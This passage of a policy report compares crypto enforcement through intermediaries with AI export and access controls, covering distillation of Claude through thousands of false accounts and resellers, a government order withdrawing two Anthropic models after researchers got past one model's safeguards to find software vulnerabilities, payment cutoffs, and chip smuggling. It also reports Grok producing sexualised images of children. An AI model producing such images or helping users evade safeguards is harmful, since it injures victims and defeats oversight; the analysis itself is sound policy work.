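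Honest customers could suffer too. Suppose distillers hold 24,000 of a developer's 10 million accounts, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 23,800 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers. A customer whose account is closed can complain, but a scientist who gets slightly worse answers may never find out. Developers should therefore alter answers only for groups of accounts with strong evidence against them.

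### Does copying explain China's progress?

The Chinese developers' best defence is that distillation is a standard technique, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic and the American agencies both call it legitimate in itself, but they object to distilling someone else's model without permission and through false accounts.

Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, though Fortune (2026) reported the complaint as an alleged violation of "corporate law". It is also awkward for American developers to object to training on other people's work. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

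How much distillation contributed to the companies' progress is harder to determine. Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", so engineering could still account for much of them. The September advisory makes a much stronger claim, calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

The volume of data doesn't show which is closer to the truth. If each exchange produces 2,000 tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek come to 300 million tokens. DeepSeek says it used 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many, in V3's main training stage. But that stage mostly teaches a model language and general knowledge. Later stages, which teach it to reason or write software, need far fewer examples. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 in one such stage for R1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would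 be plenty for that kind of training, and a few hundred thousand good ones could make a noticeable difference.

The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the data the company got through distillation. The figure isn't the full cost of the model, but DeepSeek had said so itself, noting that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because Chinese developers' apparent success partly reflects copying, and large-scale copying also needs advanced chips. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker, because Anthropic's chips produce the answers and the copier needs its own chips only to train on them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at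 detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If those companies shut distillers out and Chinese models then fell further behind, that would be much better evidence than anyone has now that Chinese developers' progress partly reflects copying.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable, which has stronger safeguards, for general use, and Mythos only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch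 for Frontier AI*).

Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this could enable a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, the order kept very little from foreign hackers. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it names the models, so others can repeat the test.

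On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press. Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable returned on 1 July. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

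The legal basis was much less secure than the speed of the withdrawal suggests. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters before to block chip sales to China. But Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with it:

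- **The wrong target.** Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as China and Russia. The order covered foreigners of every nationality and did not say which military uses the models served.
- **No obvious release.** Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A Claude user sees answers and never sees the weights. BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology doesn't count.
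- **A weak argument from distillation.** Commerce could reply that enough answers let a rival rebuild part of the model. But a programmer can also work out some of a program's original code from the finished software, and the export rules don't treat sharing finished software with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, suggesting that the models' answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But Rozenshtein wrote this before the letter became public. The letter named the models and did not mention particular answers, which makes that defence harder. Rozenshtein also pointed out that the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act because export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

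No court decided the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed seventeen months after Nvidia stopped supplying it, but a letter to Anthropic, an American developer, worked in an evening. The company's staff, servers and much of its business were within the government's reach, so ignoring the letter while it argued about the law would have been very risky.

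The speed had a drawback. A technology industry source told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington might switch it off. The government also got OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, just by asking (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. After what happened to Anthropic, companies may well treat government requests as orders.

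### Civitai loses its card processor

In 2020, Visa and Mastercard put pressure on a legal website, Pornhub, by cutting ties with it over allegations about its videos. In 2025, payment processors put similar pressure on Civitai, an American site where people share image-making AI models and pay to generate pictures. The news site 404 Media had repeatedly reported that people used Civitai to make sexual images of others without their consent.

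Civitai (2025) says processors told it in January to remove all adult content or lose card payments. As a compromise, Civitai banned depictions of incest and self-harm, among other things, and ended payments for content that showed real people (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). The processor still stopped serving the site on 22 May, a day earlier than it had said it would, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025).

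The number of people buying Civitai's in-site currency fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The site survived on gift cards and crypto, and in October it opened a separate version without adult content that took cards. The card ban may not explain the whole fall, since some customers may have left because of the new content rules. But the ban did more damage than the complaints that made drug spammers change banks, because Civitai searched for months for a new processor that would accept its adult content and found none.

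Tensor.Art, a rival, came under the same pressure and "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and those depicting real celebrities, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports. In August 2025, attorneys general from 47 American states and territories wrote to six payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. The letter asked the companies to be "more aggressive" in cutting off tools that make sexual deepfakes, according to Payment Expert's *US Attorneys General press payments firms to act on AI image monetisation* (2025). Attorneys general Coleman of Kentucky and Campbell of Massachusetts were among the signatories of the letter, and no order backed its request.

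Payment companies have been less strict with larger businesses. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it* contrasted the card companies' response to Grok with their long record of acting against such material. Apple did threaten to remove Grok from its app store. Civitai, a much smaller business, lost its payment processor even though it had changed its rules.

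### Has a government used payments against AI?

There seems to be no public case of a government ordering banks or card networks to cut off an AI developer because of its models, or a customer for buying computing power. The attorneys general came closest, but they were targeting deepfake tools. The United States has blocked payments to at least one company that also develops AI, the Russian bank Sberbank, but it did so over the war in Ukraine and before Sberbank released its chatbot. It has also barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, but that ban doesn't stop SenseTime's customers from paying it.

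Such an order could seriously harm a developer that sells subscriptions abroad. It would be much less useful against distillers, because a card network doesn't see the questions a customer asks the model. It sees only the seller's name and type of business, the amount, the date and the bank that issued the card.

The payment amounts wouldn't reveal much either. At 2,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, a typical price for Claude Sonnet's answers in 2025, the 16 million exchanges would have cost around $480,000. That is $20 for each of the 24,000 accounts, the price of one month of an ordinary subscription. If the exchanges were long programming sessions, they would have cost several times more, but even a $100 payment to Anthropic isn't suspicious.

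Buying through a reseller hides more from the card network. The network sees the reseller pay Anthropic and may separately see a customer pay the reseller, but it cannot match the two payments. If the customer pays the reseller in a stablecoin, that payment never reaches the card network. A stablecoin issuer such as Tether could freeze the reseller's address, but someone would first have to identify its owner.

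Buyers of computing, by contrast, usually pay for large contracts by bank transfer, so their bank sees the payment to a data centre and can ask what it is for. But if the buyer is a Malaysian company with a hidden Chinese owner, the bank has as much trouble discovering the owner as the cloud provider does.

Payment details may be most useful to the developer itself. Shared payment methods were among the clues that helped Anthropic connect DeepSeek's accounts, even though no payment company had refused a transaction. Seeing one card on 40 accounts can help a developer connect them, especially if other developers have seen the same card.

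### What open weights put out of reach

None of these checks works on a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can run their own copy without an account, so the developer has no payments to refuse and no requests to inspect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The American framework for testing new models before release doesn't try to restrict open models afterward, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

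The value of account checks therefore depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. If the gap were three months, someone who lost access to Claude in December could download a model about as good by March. Even a short delay gives defenders some time to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, so account checks are still worth having for the newest models.

But an open model can be useful to an attacker without matching the newest closed one. Anthropic says models much weaker than Fable could reproduce the attack demonstrated in the Amazon report that led to the June order.

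Distillation makes the lag harder to preserve. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, closing its accounts afterwards could not undo that training.

Anyone who runs an open model still needs chips, but not many. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so two servers, with 16 chips between them, can run the model. Under the November rule, a data centre can rent about 50 times as many chips to Chinese companies before it needs a licence.

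## What the cases share and where crypto and AI differ

The crypto record fits some parts of AI much better than others, and the five questions drawn from Kraakman's conditions help show which. A person running an open model on two servers is in much the same position as a Tornado Cash user, because the tool's makers can no longer take it away, but a company that needs 10,000 Nvidia chips is in a very different position.

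| Case | Can a firm stop the activity? | Can the law reach the firm? | Can the firm see the target? | What does complying cost it? | How fast can the target replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks: Binance and Huione | Only the flow of ordinary money | Yes | Binance, yes; Huione, only if a payment names it | Fees | Weeks to months |
| Garantex | Tether could, while Garantex held USDT | Yes | After tracing wallets that changed daily | Very little | Days |
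| Tornado Cash | No | Only the firms around it | Yes, its addresses are public | Small fees | Seconds to minutes |
| Stablecoin issuers: Iran and the Binance theft | Yes for their own tokens, no for ether | Yes | Once somebody traces the money | Very little | Minutes, at a loss |
| App stores | Only new downloads and updates | Yes | Yes, unless the app hides what it does | Very little | At once, through a browser |
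| Chip vendors: Nvidia and Megaspeed | Future sales only | Yes | Rarely beyond the first buyer | Large sales, though others want the chips | Another reseller quickly, an equal chip in years |
| Cloud providers | Each can stop its own tenant | Mostly since November 2026, through its chips | Chips and hours, but often not the owner | Possibly its main tenant | Nobody has measured it |
| Hosted AI models | Yes, for the developer's own model | Yes | The questions, but often not the customer | Little, since it protects the product | Almost at once, through resellers |

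Hardly any firm could stop an activity outright. Tether came closest with Garantex, but the exchange's successor, Grinex, was advertising for customers within days. Usually, a firm stopped one part of the activity, such as bank transfers or new downloads, and the rest continued.

The answers about legal reach are nearly all yes, partly because regulators press the firms they can reach, and those are the firms with a record to study. The firms they can't reach appear as replacements, like A7A5's issuer in Kyrgyzstan. A yes in that column is very weak evidence of whether the enforcement worked.

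Crypto and AI differ most clearly in why firms fail to see a target. The crypto firms failed for several different reasons, but in all three AI rows the problem is that the firm doesn't reliably know who is behind the order.

Complying costs most of these firms little, but it is expensive for the chip vendors and cloud providers that controls on AI computing depend on. AI controls do have an advantage in the last column, because an equally good chip is the only replacement that takes years.

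### Why the headline figures can't be ranked

Tornado Cash lost 72% of its weekly traffic after it was sanctioned, issuers and others stopped about 44% of the Binance theft, and smugglers took perhaps 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the Tornado Cash sanctions worked best.

The first figure measures a fall in use, and it includes honest people who stopped using the mixer as well as criminals. The second is a share of a fixed sum of money. The third is a count of failures with no total to compare it with, and how serious it looks depends on the total chosen. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's sales at 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and Huawei's production at 800,000. The smuggled chips equal about 3% of Nvidia's sales, which suggests a well-run control, but about 17% of Huawei's production, which suggests a serious failure. (The years don't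 match, but a year's difference wouldn't close the gap between those percentages.)

None of the three figures measures what regulators presumably care about most, which is how much less laundering or model training took place.

### Four patterns and the cases that fit them badly

Firms that can disable what they've sold can do much more than firms that can't. Tether disabled $971 million while it was in the thieves' wallet, whereas Nvidia could only refuse Megaspeed's next order. Hosted models fit this pattern worst. Anthropic can close an account in seconds and has good reason to, yet it says three Chinese developers made 16 million exchanges with Claude, and closing their accounts couldn't take back the answers they already had. The power to disable something is therefore most useful when the target has to keep holding it, like a token, and does little once the target has got its value.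 The effect also depends on who has that power, since A7A5's operators used theirs to get around sanctions.

Targets that want a market tend to comply with its rules. Binance and KuCoin registered in India, and xAI changed Grok to keep its place on the iPhone. But the regulator has to offer a lawful way in, which the Philippines did not. The chip case fits this pattern least. Chinese developers badly want Nvidia's best chips, but they cannot get a Blackwell legally by registering, paying a fine or accepting a monitor, so they give up very little by trying illegal routes. Even the older H200 is hard to get. Nvidia said in March 2026 that it had American licences to sell it to China, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* describes shipments stalled by barriers on both sides.

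Targets that don't want access to the market, or can't get it, usually rebuild somewhere else, as Huione's payments company did under the name H-Pay. Garantex had a successor, Grinex, ready before the police arrived. But when Grinex closed, nothing seems to have replaced it, perhaps because a new successor would need other exchanges to trade with and fewer were willing.

The last pattern is that the outcome depends on the least compliant intermediary the target can reach. Titan Builder kept processing Tornado Cash transactions after most of its competitors had refused them, and THORChain carried most of the ether stolen from Bybit. If ten firms offer the same service and each has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35% (0.9¹⁰), so the target finds a supplier about 65% of the time. If the target instead needs three different services, each from a single firm with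 only a 50% chance of refusing, it gets all three just 12.5% of the time (0.5³).

The calculation assumes that firms decide independently, but they often don't. Builders responsible for 89% of Ethereum's blocks stopped including the mixer's transactions at about the same time. The calculation still explains why the Binance theft fits the pattern worst. The weakest firm decides the outcome only when the target can use it instead of the others, and USDT has only one issuer, so no laxer competitor could unfreeze it.

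### Reasons to expect tighter control over AI

Training a large model requires advanced chips, a building with enough power and cooling, and fast connections between the machines. Because a developer needs all of these, it is more vulnerable to losing any one of them than a money launderer usually is to losing a single intermediary, although most of these inputs have more than one supplier.

Advanced chips are the exception because their makers are hard to replace. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, TSMC dominated the manufacture of the most advanced processors as of 2023, and Samsung and Intel were the only other makers. Three banks once handled most spam sales, but a spammer could open an account at a fourth in weeks, whereas a new chip factory takes years and a great deal of equipment that only a few companies make.

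Chips are also hard to hide. A thief can send $100 million of ether in one transaction, while the same value of Blackwell chips filled 32 racks in Jakarta. Somebody has to ship and insure those racks, find floor space and pay for electricity. Each step involves another person who might notice something or keep a record.

Chips also have a limited life, whereas bitcoin stolen ten years ago can still be spent like any other. A chip eventually fails, and it usually becomes uneconomic to run before then. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor, Blackwell. A developer relying on smuggled chips must therefore keep smuggling to stay competitive, which gives enforcers repeated chances to catch it. A mistake with chips sets enforcers back a few years, but they can't recover at all from a mistake with published weights.

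Enforcers also have more time to act in AI than in crypto. The Binance thieves needed willing trading partners for only about 20 minutes. Training a large model ties up chips for weeks or months, so a cloud provider that takes two weeks to identify a customer can still stop much of the training run.

### Reasons to expect looser control

Crypto investigators can trace funds on a public ledger, but chip investigators have no comparable record. Reporters at ICIJ followed $408 million from Huione to Binance without needing anyone's permission. Gigabyte learned that one of its racks was in Shanghai from serial numbers in Chinese documents, about a year after shipping it. Chips are also hard for customs officers to detect because, as Ansari notes, they don't give off detectable radiation as nuclear material does.

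Chip sellers have also had less reason to look for violations. Schneier on Security's *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up* argues that large banks employ thousands of compliance staff because they expect massive fines when they fail, while chip companies have consistently put revenue first. It adds that BIS lacks the people, technology and money to enforce its rules across the board. The essay cites a $95 million export penalty against Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. Binance paid about 45 times as much. Two penalties for different offences are weak evidence, but one the size of Binance's probably gives compliance officers a stronger case for a bigger budget.

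Intermediaries' incentives are changing. In February 2026, Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* described American enforcement reaching freight forwarders, banks and data-centre operators as well as manufacturers. DayOne's rapid break with Speedmatrix suggests that data-centre operators now recognise the risk.

Rules are harder to enforce on rented compute because the tenant owns no hardware that authorities could seize. If the authorities in Malaysia had raided the data centre after the four engineers flew home, the tenant would have lost the rest of its lease but kept the model.

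Copied weights are even harder to control, and in one respect they are a bigger problem for regulators than Tornado Cash. A mixer gives thieves less cover once most other users have left, but a downloaded model works equally well however many people use it, so persuading honest users to give it up would not make it less useful to anyone else.

Developers can also now improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or use other software. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that some of a model's ability therefore comes from everyday use instead of the training run. The more this happens, the less a regulator gains from watching for training runs that use thousands of chips for months.

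The arguments for tighter control are good, but they concern chips and large training runs. The arguments for looser control are strongest for rented computing and finished models, where it helps little that chips are physical objects. The main objection that applies to the chips themselves is that they have no ledger, and location checks could partly address it.

### What other comparisons with finance conclude

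Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that AI compute providers check their customers as banks do. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call the idea "a natural extension of its success in finance". The Binance case gives reason to doubt that success. Huione sent Binance account holders over $1 million a day even while Binance had two outside monitors and a duty to know its customers.

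Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* compares cloud providers to banks because regulated activity has to pass through both. As Ansari summarises it, the paper suggests copying the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), through which governments agree on common anti-money-laundering standards and review one another's compliance without a treaty. Ansari objects that bank rules work through banks, but a company that owns its chips has no intermediary. Crypto users can likewise avoid intermediaries by holding their own keys.

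*Beyond Training* compares the supervision of AI use with anti-money-laundering rules, drug safety monitoring and aviation accident reporting, and finds anti-money-laundering rules the closest match. Ansari concludes that intermediaries can check customers at very large scale and that regulators must keep adjusting the reporting thresholds. The third lesson is that financial rules have survived cross-border evasion only because governments spent thirty years building shared institutions of a kind AI lacks, such as the FATF and a network through which national financial intelligence units exchange information.

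The same paper rates twenty ways of monitoring or restricting AI models in use. Fifteen already rely on commercial products, but none is adequate against an operator that has a state's resources and runs its own systems. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty and gave five of them the same rating.

*Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) has much better data, though on ordinary electronics and machinery. It tracks Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", 50 categories of products that its weapons makers need.

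| Period | Average imports a month |
|---|---|
| Before the controls of early 2022 | $1.08 billion |
| Initial drop | $0.59 billion |
| After the rebound | $1.06 billion |

Direct shipments from the countries imposing controls fell from 51% of the total in 2021 to 6% in 2023, while mainland China's share rose from 27% to 56%. The recovery in dollar value overstates the recovery in quantity because Russia was paying more for each item. Even so, the controls seem to have rerouted goods far more than they stopped them from reaching Russia.

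Hilgenstock and colleagues argue that banks built compliance departments once the likely fines exceeded the cost, and that manufacturers have not faced the same incentive. The researchers want manufacturers to adopt banks' customer checks, and banks to help police the trade in goods, because every sale involves a payment.

The first proposal has held up better than the second. A payment order doesn't show a bank what is in the crate, so the paper also proposes giving banks more information about the goods. Payments through Russia's A7 network, which started later that year, may never reach a Western bank's screening software.

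Washington has brought in some bank-style checks without adopting a worldwide rule. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says the government has applied many of the abandoned diffusion rule's customer checks in individual deals. Such deals are easier to negotiate than a worldwide rule, but a company that wants to avoid the checks can look for a country without a deal.

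### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers the best-known theory of why enforcement through intermediaries works. It argues that businesses in economic networks connect to whoever already has the most connections, because that is cheaper and more useful, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. SWIFT became a hub for bank messages. Nobody designed these hubs as weapons, but a government with authority over one can use it in two ways.

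The "panopticon effect" is the ability to learn what others are doing from the information that passes through the hub. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut them off from the hub. A government can use either only if the hub is on its territory and it has the laws and agencies to give the hub orders. On the internet, the United States could make technology companies hand over data, but it had no equivalent of its banking powers to make them exclude other countries. SWIFT was within the European Union's jurisdiction, but the EU had no agency like OFAC, so it could act only when its member states agreed.

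Crypto enforcement has generally used the two effects together. Investigators trace the money on the public ledger, and then an issuer or exchange blocks it. With AI chips, the United States has a strong chokepoint but little information about what happens to the chips once they pass it. The Chip Security Act would mainly supply that information.

In the theory, governments and companies stay connected to a hub only while leaving would hurt them more than staying. Farrell and Newman warn that the more a powerful state uses its position, the harder others will work to protect themselves, by withdrawing from the network or building another one. They thought the most damage would be done if allies defected, because allies own hubs of their own or could credibly set them up.

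Two of their examples now look prescient. One was Russia's reported interest in a blockchain payment system for its neighbours, which might weaken a financial chokepoint but would be unattractive to governments that like control. A7A5 appeared in Kyrgyzstan about six years later, and its backers kept control through an issuer that could destroy and reissue the tokens. The other was ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. When the United States cut it off from American suppliers in 2018, Beijing began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips.

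*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of bargaining advantage, which helps explain when targets rebuild. A target has a reason to comply if that would get the threat lifted, but a permanent ban mainly gives it a reason to find another supplier. Binance bargained because it could end the pressure by pleading guilty and paying. A Chinese developer can't do anything to become eligible for a Blackwell chip.

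### Have chip controls created their own competition?

Huawei is the most important of the other suppliers. Epoch AI's estimates compare it with Nvidia:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading 2026 chip, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations a second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |

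Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much work, so its total output of computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three or four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. These figures don't account for Huawei's software, which is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, it could not finish a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

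The evidence on chip quantity favors those who think the controls delayed China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that Huawei would reach only 5% of Nvidia's computing output in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on what it called very aggressive assumptions. One assumption was that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. The usual forecasts of Chinese production were therefore far too low, which is a reason for caution about the next ones, but the conclusion that Huawei is far behind still holds because Nvidia was growing too.

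SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more bullish, estimating that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But besides dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, AI chips need a very fast kind of memory called high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei is short of it. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year, only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory.

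Huawei's substitute for American technology has depended on foreign parts, much as A7A5 depended on USDT. A teardown of its best chip from 2025 found dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The other side has strong evidence about demand. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei has orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and expects its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. It also reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, describes the same shift in servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites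 analysts who expect Chinese designs to take nearly all of the Chinese market.

A 90% share at home is compatible with 4% of Nvidia's output because Chinese customers are buying Chinese chips and there aren't enough of them. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought one of its next chips forward by nine months and admits that supply can't keep up. Huawei is also looking at foreign markets, including Malaysia and Egypt, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Malaysia is one of the five countries where American chips now need a licence, so the November rule may help Huawei find customers if it has chips to spare.

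Large orders can also improve the product. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips push Huawei's to their limits, find the faults and help to fix its software. It considers the cycle real but at an early stage, since the same developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Ansari cites a formal model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls can likewise backfire by speeding up a rival's own development, while very loose ones get evaded.

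The controls are not the only reason China is trying to rely less on foreign chips. Beijing was already reconsidering that reliance in 2018, four years before the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips. The controls send customers to Huawei, but they also deny it the machines and memory it needs to serve them.

Regulators have more control over the supply of chips than over the supply of crypto tokens. A7 could create a token quickly, but few people outside its network would accept it. Huawei has eager customers but can't make enough chips. Governments can do little to stop someone creating a new token, but they can withhold chipmaking equipment as long as the allies whose companies make it agree.

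Evidence to the end of 2026 suggests that the controls on chip sales gave Chinese companies a strong reason to switch to Huawei and kept Huawei small as a supplier. Rented computing weakens that result. Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s abroad, about three-quarters of what Huawei will make this year. The first figure is a stock and the second is a year's production, but it is hard to argue that the controls are working well if customers can rent so many of the chips instead.

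How long the advantage will last is uncertain. Ansari estimates that chipmaking could spread enough to undermine controls built into hardware by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. Epoch AI's figures fit the later date better. Even if Chinese memory production grows rapidly, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

The more ambitious controls, such as chips that securely count their own operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If companies started now, the chips would come into general use sometime between 2032 and the end of 2034. That is too late under Ansari's pessimistic assumptions, but leaves at least a year to spare under the optimistic ones.
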